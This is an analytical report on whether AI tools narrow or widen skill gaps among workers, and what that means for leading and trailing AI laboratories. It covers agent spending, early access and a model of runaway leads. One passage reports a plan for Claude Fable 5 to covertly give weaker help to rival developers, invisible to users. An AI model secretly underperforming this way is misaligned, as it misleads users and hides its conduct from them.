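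Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions but acted on different suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a model to guess whether a business was weak or strong, and it did no better than chance from either the owner's messages or the AI's replies. The average owner received about 24 suggestions. Weaker owners with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to report advertising or cutting prices, which can easily lose money if it doesn't bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their own business. For example, one started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found an alternative source of power for blackouts. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access."

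The explanation is less certain than the result. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the weaker owners' losses to their seeking help with harder tasks. They later attributed the losses to which advice the owners chose instead. Both explanations came from exploring the messages after the trial, which was not designed to tell them apart. Four in five participants had never used a chatbot, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, and owners might be more sceptical of generic advice after a year or two of receiving it.

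Studies of entrepreneurs also disagree. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* describes one in which AI did most to encourage people without management experience or advanced business education to start a business. But that finding is about starting a business, while the Kenyan trial measured how well people ran theirs, by revenue and profit.

### Doing another specialist's job

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment at IG Group, a British financial trading company. The experiment tested whether AI could let people do someone else's job, whereas everyone in Kenya was doing their own. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, who regularly wrote investing articles for the company's website, 26 marketing employees, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists. All of them had to outline an article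 and then write it, and the researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tools.

Without AI, the web analysts' outlines were clearly better than everyone else's. With it, the differences disappeared. The article itself was harder for the technology specialists, even with AI, as the scores out of five in Rand (2026), *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, show:

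| Group, all with AI | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

AI brought the marketing staff almost level with the web analysts on the article, but left the technology specialists about 13% behind. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, explain that the technology specialists often made the AI's draft worse by editing it. They were used to technical documents, so they shortened the text and cut the persuasive language and calls to action that a marketing article needs. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. The specialists might have scored higher by pasting in the draft unchanged, as most people did in the ChatGPT writing experiment.

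In this experiment, AI levelled skill differences in planning the article but not in writing it. The outline followed a template, which an employee could fill in with standard headings and keywords. Writing the article involved many small decisions about tone and emphasis, and people needed to know the audience to make them well. Whether AI levels skill differences in a task seems to depend more on how much of the knowledge it needs is written down than on whether the task comes early or late in a project.

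The experiment was small, with only a dozen web analysts divided between those with AI and those without. It also only partly supports the view that AI rewards expertise. The technology specialists scored lower than the web analysts even when both had AI, which shows a limit to levelling. But the gap may still have been smaller than it was without AI, so the scores do not prove that AI helped the web analysts more.

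### Evidence from scientists

Research scientists would be a closer comparison with AI laboratories, and for a few months there seemed to be strong evidence about them. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. It reported that the top materials scientists had gained the most from the tool. Prominent economists praised the paper, and the European Central Bank referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

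After an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT Economics, 2025) that it had no confidence in the veracity of the research and that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. The paper's results, which may still appear in older articles and reports, are not evidence about scientists or about who gains from AI.

Interviews with researchers suggest, if anything, the opposite. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) reports that participants who used AI in their main field and in a second one they knew less well found it most helpful where they knew least. One said it taught her little about operations management, her own subject, but did teach her about labour economics. The interviews covered how useful participants found AI, not the quality of the research that followed. All the participants were also practised researchers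 who knew how to follow up an unfamiliar term and check what they found, so a complete beginner might not have benefited in the same way.

### Where the user's knowledge comes in

The studies suggest that people using AI need their own knowledge at several points. Suppose, for example, that a researcher wants to improve a model by removing low-quality text from its training data, and has an agent that can write all the code.

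The researcher first has to choose a problem. The agent can propose twenty ways of filtering the text, but the researcher may have enough computing power to test only three. Someone who has seen similar filters fail on larger models will choose differently from someone who picks the three that sound most sensible. The Kenyan owners faced a similar choice among their two dozen suggestions.

Then the researcher has to specify the result. A fair test needs two models trained with the same amount of computing power and a measure of quality that the filter does not affect by accident. If the instructions leave this out, the agent may run a comparison that cannot answer the question. In Anthropic's study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. So knowing exactly what the result should look like mattered more than being able to write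 the code, which is why the accountant could count as an expert.

Finally, someone has to catch errors. If the filtered model does much better on a test, an experienced researcher may suspect that some of the test questions were in its training data, while a less experienced one may accept the result and base the next six experiments on it. The consultants whose spreadsheet misled GPT-4 faced a similar problem.

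Agents make expertise more important because they do more work between human decisions, so each instruction now leads to hours of useful or wasted work, depending on its quality. On this account, better models could increase the returns to expertise even if they make fewer mistakes.

Better models could also reduce the advantage of knowing the work. Users need less knowledge when a model chooses sensible experiments, prompts them for missing details and checks for leaked test questions. Anthropic lists a shrinking expert advantage as something to watch for, because it would suggest that models had begun to supply the judgment themselves. Over the seven months of its study, success rates rose for both software professionals and other users, and the gap between them stayed about the same. But this comparison is between occupations, so it is weak evidence about whether the advantage of knowing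 the task itself was changing.

### What this would mean for a trailing laboratory

Defenders of this view would expect a strong model to help a leading laboratory more than a trailing one, even if both had the same access. The leading laboratory's researchers have already trained the most capable models, so they know which promising ideas failed, including many that nobody published, and what a healthy training run looks like at that scale. If an agent suggests twenty experiments, they can rule out several immediately, whereas researchers at the trailing laboratory would have to run those experiments to learn that they don't work.

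The Kenyan result suggests that a trailing laboratory could end up worse off by taking AI advice. Weaker business owners went wrong by spending money on sensible-sounding ideas that did not suit their business. A trailing laboratory, which has less computing power than the leaders, could similarly waste it on research that a model suggested but better-informed people would have avoided.

But staff at a trailing laboratory know their work far better than the owners in Kenya, who had typically been in business for about a year, or the novices in Anthropic's study, who hardly understood what they were asking for. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, were only months behind the leaders by the company's own estimate. On Anthropic's scale, such people would almost certainly rate as intermediate or higher at most of their work, and people at that level already get most of the benefit. In the IG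 Group experiment, they would resemble the marketing staff, who knew enough about the web analysts' work to nearly match them with AI. If expertise helps in AI research as it did in these two studies, a trailing laboratory's staff are competent enough to get most of the benefit.

A small difference in success rates could matter if it builds up over a long project. Above the novice levels, the largest gap consistent with Anthropic's figures is 28% against 33%. If a project has five steps with these success rates and one failure ends it, the stronger team will complete more than twice as many projects as the weaker one. If each team can retry any step that fails, the weaker one needs only about 18% more attempts. But a team can retry only the failures it notices, so the stronger team's advantage depends on how often the weaker one mistakes a bad result for a good one.

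The studies also provide little evidence about differences among the very best. The top rating on Anthropic's scale is "expert", and most of the tasks it covers are ordinary, such as fixing code or analysing data. Someone who has led the training of a frontier model and someone who has only read about it could both receive that rating for the same debugging session. Daniotti and colleagues note that elite programmers, who may be responsible for the most important advances, need separate study. If the step from competence to mastery is much larger in frontier research than in everyday coding, a leading laboratory's researchers could gain a good deal more from the same model.

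## The case that access, timing and spending decide which laboratory gains

The arguments about levelling and expertise both rely on comparisons between people who use the same model. Competing laboratories often use different models, because the developer of the best one can use it first, pays only what it costs to run, and can refuse to sell it to its competitors.

People who hold the third view think these advantages matter more than whether AI helps weaker or stronger researchers most. Suppose a leading laboratory produces 120 units of research a year and a trailing one produces 100. If both use the same model, and it raises the leader's output by 30% and the trailing laboratory's by 50%, they reach 156 and 150, and the gap shrinks from 20 units to 6. But if the leader already has a newer model that raises its output by 60%, it reaches 192 and the gap grows to 42, even though AI would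 help the trailing laboratory more if both had the same model.

### Using a model before anyone else can

OpenAI had its GPT-6 Astra model weeks before customers did. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that customers began to receive it only days before 6 September 2026. OpenAI was already running training experiments on Astra-class models in July, but these don't prove that researchers were using Astra as an assistant.

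OpenAI reports that its median researcher used about $150 worth of agents a day in June and early July, and about $600 worth in August. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when staff gained access to Astra in late July. If so, they had it for five or six weeks before anyone outside the company. But OpenAI values this use at customer prices, so a switch to a more expensive model would raise the figure even if researchers used agents no more than before.

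Safety rules can shorten such a head start. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allotted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI lost time on its newest model but left little of its computing power idle.

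The value of a few months' head start is uncertain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an OpenAI survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. A head start is probably worth less than the survey suggests, because the choice was hypothetical and a trailing laboratory without the newest agents can still use older ones.

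Early access to a model is worth more when new models come out quickly. If a developer uses each model for six weeks while testing it before release, and releases one every 24 weeks, its customers are a model behind for a quarter of the time. If it releases one every 12 weeks and testing still takes six weeks, they are behind for half the time.

Some models are released to only a few customers, and others are withdrawn after release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A rival laboratory outside that group could not buy it. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1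 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes that order and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A laboratory that relies on a competitor's model therefore risks losing it at short notice.

A seller can also supply a weaker version to its rivals. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its new Claude Fable 5 would be less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them. Users would not be able to see this limit, unlike the company's limits on hacking and biology. Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model's workings to make its help worse, rather than have it refuse or pass the request to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of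 organisations. These would presumably have included the trailing developers that could gain most.

Willison reports that Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers. But the episode showed that a developer could do this, and customers would have struggled to detect it. A trailing laboratory might have blamed its own staff for the poor results.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed the opposite policy in response to the same concern. In a thread that Willison quotes, he argued that a leading laboratory that wants to slow AI down should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard did not favour a slowdown, but he thought this would stop the frontier advancing and avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. The pause would last only until another laboratory caught up, because a rival with the model could overtake its maker. Both Howard's proposal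 and Anthropic's policy rest on the belief that access to the best model affects who leads.

### The cost of using agents as heavily as OpenAI

A laboratory with access to a strong model still has to pay to run it. OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how much its researchers use agents, one for August and one for October. The August figures come from the company's own post. The October median and running time come from The Rundown AI, and the October figure for the heaviest users comes from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

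| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Heaviest users, per day | Over $7,000 (90th percentile) | Up to $23,000 ("top researchers") |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour days | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |

In October, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. The median researcher's use had quadrupled in about two months. This fits Emberson's estimate for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

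At $2,400 a day, one researcher's agents would cost an outside customer about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A laboratory with 20 researchers would pay $12 million, and one with 1,000 would pay $600 million. Matching OpenAI would cost more than this, because a few heavy users raise the average well above the median. In August, for example, if a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% used at least $600, the average was at least $940.

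OpenAI itself probably pays much less. As The Rundown AI points out, the figures are based on published prices, not what the company spends to run the agents. Competitors pay a price meant to leave the seller a profit, while OpenAI pays for chips and electricity. But its agents also take up chips that could serve customers or run experiments.

These figures show that OpenAI can afford to try far more things than a small laboratory could, but they don't measure how many of those things were worth trying. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full day to the running time, and agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI also complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor work.

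### The same models, used differently

Money does not explain all of the variation in use. Within OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile used more than ten times as much AI as the median researcher in August. Kahn suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most are more hesitant. The researchers' jobs probably differ too, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

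Differences between companies are also large. *From assistance to execution* (OpenAI, 2026) ranks business customers each month by how many tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) OpenAI's models produce per active user. In January, the top tenth produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. By June the figure was 8.3 times, although both groups had access to the same models.

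Among the industries in OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the June gap was widest in information and technology (11.7 times) and narrowest in manufacturing (5.3 times).

The top tenth of firms will always use more than the middle, because OpenAI ranks firms by usage. The growth of the gap is more interesting, but it doesn't show that the same firms kept pulling ahead, since OpenAI ranks them again each month. Much of the growth may come from some firms adopting coding agents earlier than others. OpenAI's agent, Codex, accounted for 64% of business customers' output tokens in June, and an agent working through a long task produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question.

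Tokens are also a poor measure of results. An agent that fixes a fault on the first attempt produces fewer tokens than one that makes four wrong repairs first, and a firm that asks for long reports will rank above one that asks for short, useful ones. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens measure business value imperfectly and treats them as a sign of how deeply firms use AI. It also earns money when firms use more tokens. To show that heavy users gain more, a study would have to compare their results, such as working products or correct research findings, with those of similar firms that use fewer tokens.

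Even so, heavy use may depend on preparation that a customer cannot buy along with the model. Plugins connect agents to a company's own data and tools. In the top firms, 21% of weekly users had agents with plugins, compared with 9% in typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* stresses that all such numbers come from the company that sells the product. A trailing laboratory would have to connect an agent to its own code, chips and records of past experiments before it could use it in the same way.

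Differences in working habits are a much smaller obstacle than a shortage of chips or a refusal to sell. Trailing AI developers employ many programmers, and some build agents themselves, so they probably resemble heavy users more than typical firms. They can also copy working habits from public descriptions. If habits were the only difference between laboratories, a trailing one could probably catch up within months.

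### When a lead feeds on itself

Early access and higher spending put a laboratory ahead for a while, but rivals usually catch up by copying methods, hiring people and buying products. A lead lasts only if it brings advantages faster than rivals can erode them. Sytsma (2026) models this mathematically in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND. The model describes a leading and a following economy, so it applies to laboratories only by analogy.

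The model tracks the gaps between the two laboratories in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. These gaps can widen one another. Better AI is easier to put to work, and wider use produces experience that helps improve it. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware, and more hardware allows wider use.

The leader starts with a temporary advantage, such as more effective research, and the model works out what happens once that has gone. The simplest case is one in which hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly to productivity. If *x* is the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, then:

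yearly change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

yearly change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which each gap would grow by itself, so a negative value means that it shrinks. The term β is the effect of wider use on quality, and ρ is the effect of better quality on use. The gaps close if two conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Catching up has to outweigh both any tendency of the gaps to grow on their own and their tendency to widen each other.

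Sytsma gives the example of λ₁ = −0.14, at which the gap in quality would halve in about five years. If λ₂ is also −0.14, then λ₁λ₂ is 0.0196. With β and ρ both at 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps still close, but only by about 4% a year in the long run. With both at 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the gaps eventually grow by about 6% a year, although each would shrink by itself.

λ₁ is the most important term because it combines the effect of copying by the follower, which lowers it, with the effect of AI that helps build better AI, which raises it. If λ₁ is above zero and wider use and better quality help each other at all, the two conditions cannot both hold, and the lead keeps growing.

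Sytsma then ran the full model, including the limits on hardware, with 4,000 combinations of values. A summary of the results, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that in 40% to 60% of the simulations the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. The share depended on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of these cases, better AI was speeding up AI progress. The leader reached the hundredfold gap without this acceleration in only 82 of the 4,000 runs, mostly by spending its extra income on hardware. The median time to reach it was about 10 years with self-accelerating AI and 14.5 years without.

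The 40% to 60% figure depends on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so it is not the probability that a lead will become permanent. Nobody yet knows the true value of λ₁, and a range that made it positive more often would have produced more runaway leads. The model also holds the rates constant, whereas a follower may find it easier to catch up when there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make runaway leads less common and turn unlimited growth into a very large but finite gap.

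Other assumptions in the model matter more for laboratories. It assumes AI can do any work that people can do, though Sytsma finds that a lead can still keep growing if AI cannot. It measures differences in national income over years or decades, while a laboratory may care about whose AI is better in a few months. It has no separate term for the leader's sales of AI to the follower, and includes them only in the general rate of catching up. For laboratories that buy from one another, those sales could decide whether the gap closes.

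### What trailing developers can still get

Defenders of the levelling view can reply that a trailing laboratory rarely lacks a strong model for long, because once a developer releases a model, its rivals can often buy access to it. In the example at the start of this section, the trailing laboratory would then also gain 50% or more from the newer model, and the leader would need another new model to restore its advantage.

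Refusing to sell has not always kept competitors from getting a laboratory's models. OpenAI and Anthropic both decline to sell to companies in China, citing fears of intellectual-property theft and harmful use, but ByteDance still gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Constantin reports that Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent also buy a lot of AI through Microsoft. ByteDance and Microsoft have discussed a further $500 million deal but had not completed it by 19 November 2026, according to 吕. If ByteDance spent the full amount on agents at the median OpenAI researcher's rate of $600,000 a year, it would pay for about 830 people's use for a year.

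This route has limits. Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models in China, and it could stop selling OpenAI's there if American politicians or OpenAI pressed hard enough. ByteDance's payments also add to the income an American company uses to buy chips, which is one of the ways a leader stays ahead in Sytsma's model.

Distillation can also be quick. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* mentions an October report that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, they did so within about two months of its release. OpenAI's staff may have had Astra only five or six weeks before its customers did, which is short compared with the time it takes to develop a new model.

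A trailing laboratory can fall back on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once the laboratory has a copy, no government order can remove it and no supplier can quietly weaken it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, so a laboratory that lost access to everything else would still have slightly old tools. But it would need chips to run them, and a laboratory short of chips has to choose between running more agents and training its own models. If each researcher keeps five or six agents busy all day, it will face that choice long before a richer competitor does.

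## Why studies of workers reach opposite results

Even if a trailing laboratory could use the same models as a leading one, it is unclear whose researchers would gain more, because studies of workers disagree. An AI assistant raised output most among the weakest agents at a support firm, but an AI adviser seems to have cost weaker business owners in Kenya money. Both studies covered real work and ranked people by their past performance.

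The studies differ in how much users had to judge the AI's answers for themselves, how researchers measured skill, whether people chose their own tasks, and whether the AI made suggestions or did the work. These differences could explain their opposite results.

| Participants | Result | Measure of skill | Task | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | Levelling | Earlier performance, tenure | Assigned | Suggested replies |
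| Consultants (shoe launch) | Levelling | Score on a first task | Assigned | Wrote answers on request |
| Adults in Argentina | Levelling | Education | Assigned | Wrote answers on request |
| Microsoft developers | Levelling (weak evidence) | Tenure, job level, earlier output | Own work | Suggested code |
| Kenyan business owners | Widening | Earlier revenue and profit | Own business | Gave advice |
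| GitHub users | Widening (weak evidence) | Experience | Own work | Wrote or suggested code |
| Claude Code users | Experts succeed more, gains unknown | Command of the task | Own work | Carried out the work |

None of the last three columns separates the levelling results from the others.

### Who has to judge the answer

Dang and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Verified, not generated* that whether AI assistance levels skill differences depends on the "judgement burden", the expertise a user needs to tell good AI output from bad. The burden is heavier when output quality varies a lot and when users have to check the output themselves. Weaker users find checking harder because they know less about the subject.

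This explanation fits the contrast between the support agents and the Kenyan owners well. The support assistant's suggestions reflected successful agents' judgment, while the Kenyan adviser left owners to choose among its ideas. The consulting experiment also fits, since consultants did better with GPT-4 on tasks where it was reliable and worse on tasks where it was misleading.

The result for Microsoft's developers is harder to explain, because they had to judge Copilot's suggestions themselves and junior staff still seem to have gained more. One possible reason is that bad code often fails to run, so even a junior developer notices the mistake within minutes, while a shopkeeper who cuts prices on bad advice may not notice for weeks.

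Dang and Nguyen tested their idea in a first-year economics course at a British university, using exam marks from 170 students in two successive years. In the second year, students received AI-generated podcasts and study guides, checked by a teaching assistant, for one half of the course. Relative to the other half, the share of marks below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points, and about three quarters of the average gain came from the lowest fifth of marks. But no students received unchecked materials, so the benefit may have come from having extra revision material rather than from the checking. Most of the estimated gain also reflects a fall of 1.61 marks out of 50 in the other half of the course, since marks in the half with AI materials rose by only 0.73.

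The explanation is also easy to fit to results after the fact. If novices gain, one can always say the output must have been reliable. Predicting who will gain on a new task requires measuring beforehand how often the model is right and how easily users can tell whether it is.

### Knowing when to rely on the AI

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating a cause. The researchers showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each one was to be over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants knew it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

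The researchers measured each person's ability as the share of photographs they judged correctly without AI. They also measured calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

Someone who is 90% confident on average but right 70% of the time has a calibration score of −20 percentage points, where zero is perfect calibration.

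Without AI, participants were right 65.5% of the time, and access to the AI raised this by 6.9 percentage points. People with low ability gained more, so the AI levelled skill differences. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more. The table gives the gains that the researchers' estimates imply for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

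| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Overconfident people tended to override the AI when it was right, and underconfident people tended to follow it when it was wrong. Overconfidence was much more common, affecting about 80% of people working alone. Of the participants who had the AI, 68% would have done better by copying its answers.

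The AI reduced the gap in accuracy between the upper and lower quarters of participants by 34%. Caplin and colleagues calculate that the reduction would have been 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because weaker participants tended to misjudge their own ability more. The 61% figure is a projection from a statistical model, since the researchers could randomly assign access to the AI but not calibration. Well-calibrated people might also be more careful, although adjusting for scores on a short intelligence test made little difference. Participants also never learned which answers were right, whereas most workers get some feedback and can adjust how much they trust a tool.

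The same pattern appears among experts, but more weakly. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more. Martin measured each radiologist's ability on other patients' X-rays, so regression to the mean is less of a concern than for the consultants. The results are still only associations, and calibration shows no clear effect in several subgroups.

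### What counts as skill

A study's result can depend on how it measures skill. In the Claude Code study, for example, success varied much more with users' command of the task than with their occupation. But different measures of skill cannot explain why the studies of support agents and Kenyan business owners reached opposite results, since both measured skill by earlier performance.

Anand and Idan (2026) compared several measures of skill in the same people in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how language models work. The students had to study for at least three hours a day for three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. Everyone then took an exam without AI, with one page of notes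 allowed.

The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average, and the other students scored 48%. Students' skill at questioning the model and checking its answers, which Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, predicted how much they gained from ChatGPT. Their grades and their scores on an earlier test of the subject did not clearly predict it. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than others if they had this skill, and much less if they did not.

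However, the paper is inconsistent about how the skill was measured. It first lists the skill among the things students rated for themselves in a survey, but later says that the researchers inferred it from behaviour and that students did not rate it. If students did rate it themselves, the ratings may partly reflect confidence or practice with ChatGPT. The analysis also covers only students who stayed in the study, and 20 dropped out of the group without language models, compared with 9 from the ChatGPT group.

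Within the ChatGPT group, some beginners also received a conceptual map, which listed the essential topics and suggested an order for studying them. They scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for beginners without one, and their scores varied less. The map seemed to help most those who were worst at using the model. Both results are tentative (p between 0.05 and 0.10). An extra hour of study a day made no difference, so knowing what to ask may have mattered more for beginners than time with the model.

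This matters to a trailing laboratory because a list of what to ask is much easier to get than years of experience. Its engineers could use a published description of how another developer trained its model to decide what to ask an AI assistant when they try something similar.

### Assigned tasks and chosen ones

In the support, writing, consulting and Argentine studies, researchers compared people doing the same kind of work. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the economist Lichtinger accepts their results but argues that they reveal little about inequality in a real workplace, where juniors and seniors do different things. A new associate at a law firm drafts memos, while a partner deals with clients and plans legal strategy. If both draft a memo in an experiment, the associate may gain more from AI, but the partner wouldn't normally draft one at work.

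The experiments also give everyone a tool and keep everyone employed. A firm might instead let AI write the memos and hire fewer associates. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. AI could therefore narrow the gap in how well people write memos while making junior lawyers worse off.

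Lichtinger's argument does not by itself show that AI rewards expertise in ordinary jobs. Suppose AI triples the speed at which a junior engineer writes code and doubles a senior's. If the junior spends 80% of the day writing code and the senior 20%, the junior can do the same day's work 2.1 times as fast and the senior only 1.1 times as fast. The junior therefore gains even more relative to the senior over the whole job than on coding alone. The result reverses if the employer no longer needs the junior, or if the senior can use the AI to do the junior's work too.

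Results also conflict among people who did their own work, with levelling at Microsoft and widening in Kenya and on GitHub.

The results may depend on how complex the assigned tasks are. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify tasks by how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how much the parts depend on one another, and how much context the worker needs. They call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. In their review, novices tended to gain most on simple tasks, while results on complex tasks were mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so a count of published studies makes levelling look more general than it is.

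### Suggesting and acting

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a theoretical model to explain why it might matter whether AI only makes suggestions or does the work itself. In the model, each person can solve any problem up to a difficulty set by how much they know. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and take problems they cannot solve to experts.

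AI that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable workers most, because they get expert help cheaply and the AI cannot replace them. AI that can also work independently mainly benefits the most knowledgeable workers, who can leave routine work to it and handle the problems it cannot solve. The least knowledgeable workers lose if an independent AI knows only as much as they do, but they can gain if it knows as much as the experts.

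Suppose, as a simplified example, that a novice can solve 4 out of 10 problems, an expert 9 and an AI 8, and that each can solve everything a less capable one can. If the AI advises both people on ten problems, the novice solves 8 and the expert still solves 9, so the difference falls from 5 to 1. If each person instead has agents working on 100 problems, the agents solve 80. The novice can add nothing, while the expert, given enough time, solves another 10. The expert's total falls from more than twice the novice's to about 1.1 times, but the difference grows from 5 problems to 10.

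Ide and Talamàs suggest that their model can reconcile the conflicting evidence, but the difference between AI that acts and AI that only suggests cannot be the whole explanation. The Kenyan AI adviser only made suggestions, but weaker business owners still did worse with it. The gap between participants in the writing experiment narrowed even though ChatGPT did nearly all the work for many of them. The model also measures benefits by income after firms have reorganised, not by output in an experiment.

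*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of people working with agents that partly supports the idea. Workers in the top quarter by skill did better than the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, and those in the bottom quarter in only 27%. The evaluators estimated skill from the same results, so some of this difference comes from how they ranked the workers. Still, if the best people can improve on an agent's work and the weakest usually cannot, expertise matters even when the agent does most of the task.

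The need for judgment fits the studies best of the four explanations, and it helps explain the others. People who choose their own tasks must decide what is worth doing, and people who direct agents must judge more work at once.

### Better work without better workers

Most of these studies measured what people could do while they had the AI. What they can do afterwards is a separate question.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

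Programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on the quiz, and those who had not scored about 67%. The AI users were not clearly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four people without AI did not. Scores differed most on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had met more errors and had to fix them. The group without AI did better at every level of programming experience.

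Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, more curious programmers may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more, because they require less thought from the user.

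A longer trial suggests that the workers who improve most while using AI can be different from those who learn most from it. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 American patent lawyers for three months, and 91 finished. AI improved the quality of their drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Junior lawyers' drafts improved more, according to Riva and colleagues. But when the lawyers later reviewed a patent draft without AI, senior lawyers who had been using AI did 0.45 standard deviations better than senior lawyers who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. The result for juniors is uncertain because only 24 of them took the final test and only seven of those had worked without AI, as a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한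 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), notes.

The support agents' results suggested that AI does not always get in the way of learning. Riva and colleagues also describe a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor lowered later exam results by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

A laboratory that loses access to a model keeps the code and data that the model helped produce, but it may lack people who can repair them. Engineers who had an agent write a new training system and never learned how it worked could run it until something broke, then struggle to find the fault. Experienced staff would probably cope better. The loss would also be smaller than in these experiments, which took away all AI help, because a laboratory could switch to an older or open-weight model. It could prepare by having some engineers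 ask for explanations and fix faults themselves, though this would slow their work.

### Features that predict levelling

The studies suggest five questions to ask about a task in AI research. The examples are only illustrations, and no experiment has tested the five together or shown which matters most.

| Question about the task | Levelling is more likely | Levelling is less likely |
|---|---|---|
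| How good is the model's own answer? | About as good as an expert's, as with standard code for preparing data | Clearly worse than an expert's, as with a proposal for a new training method |
| Could the model have learned the solution? | Yes, as with a common software error | No, as with a method known only inside one laboratory |
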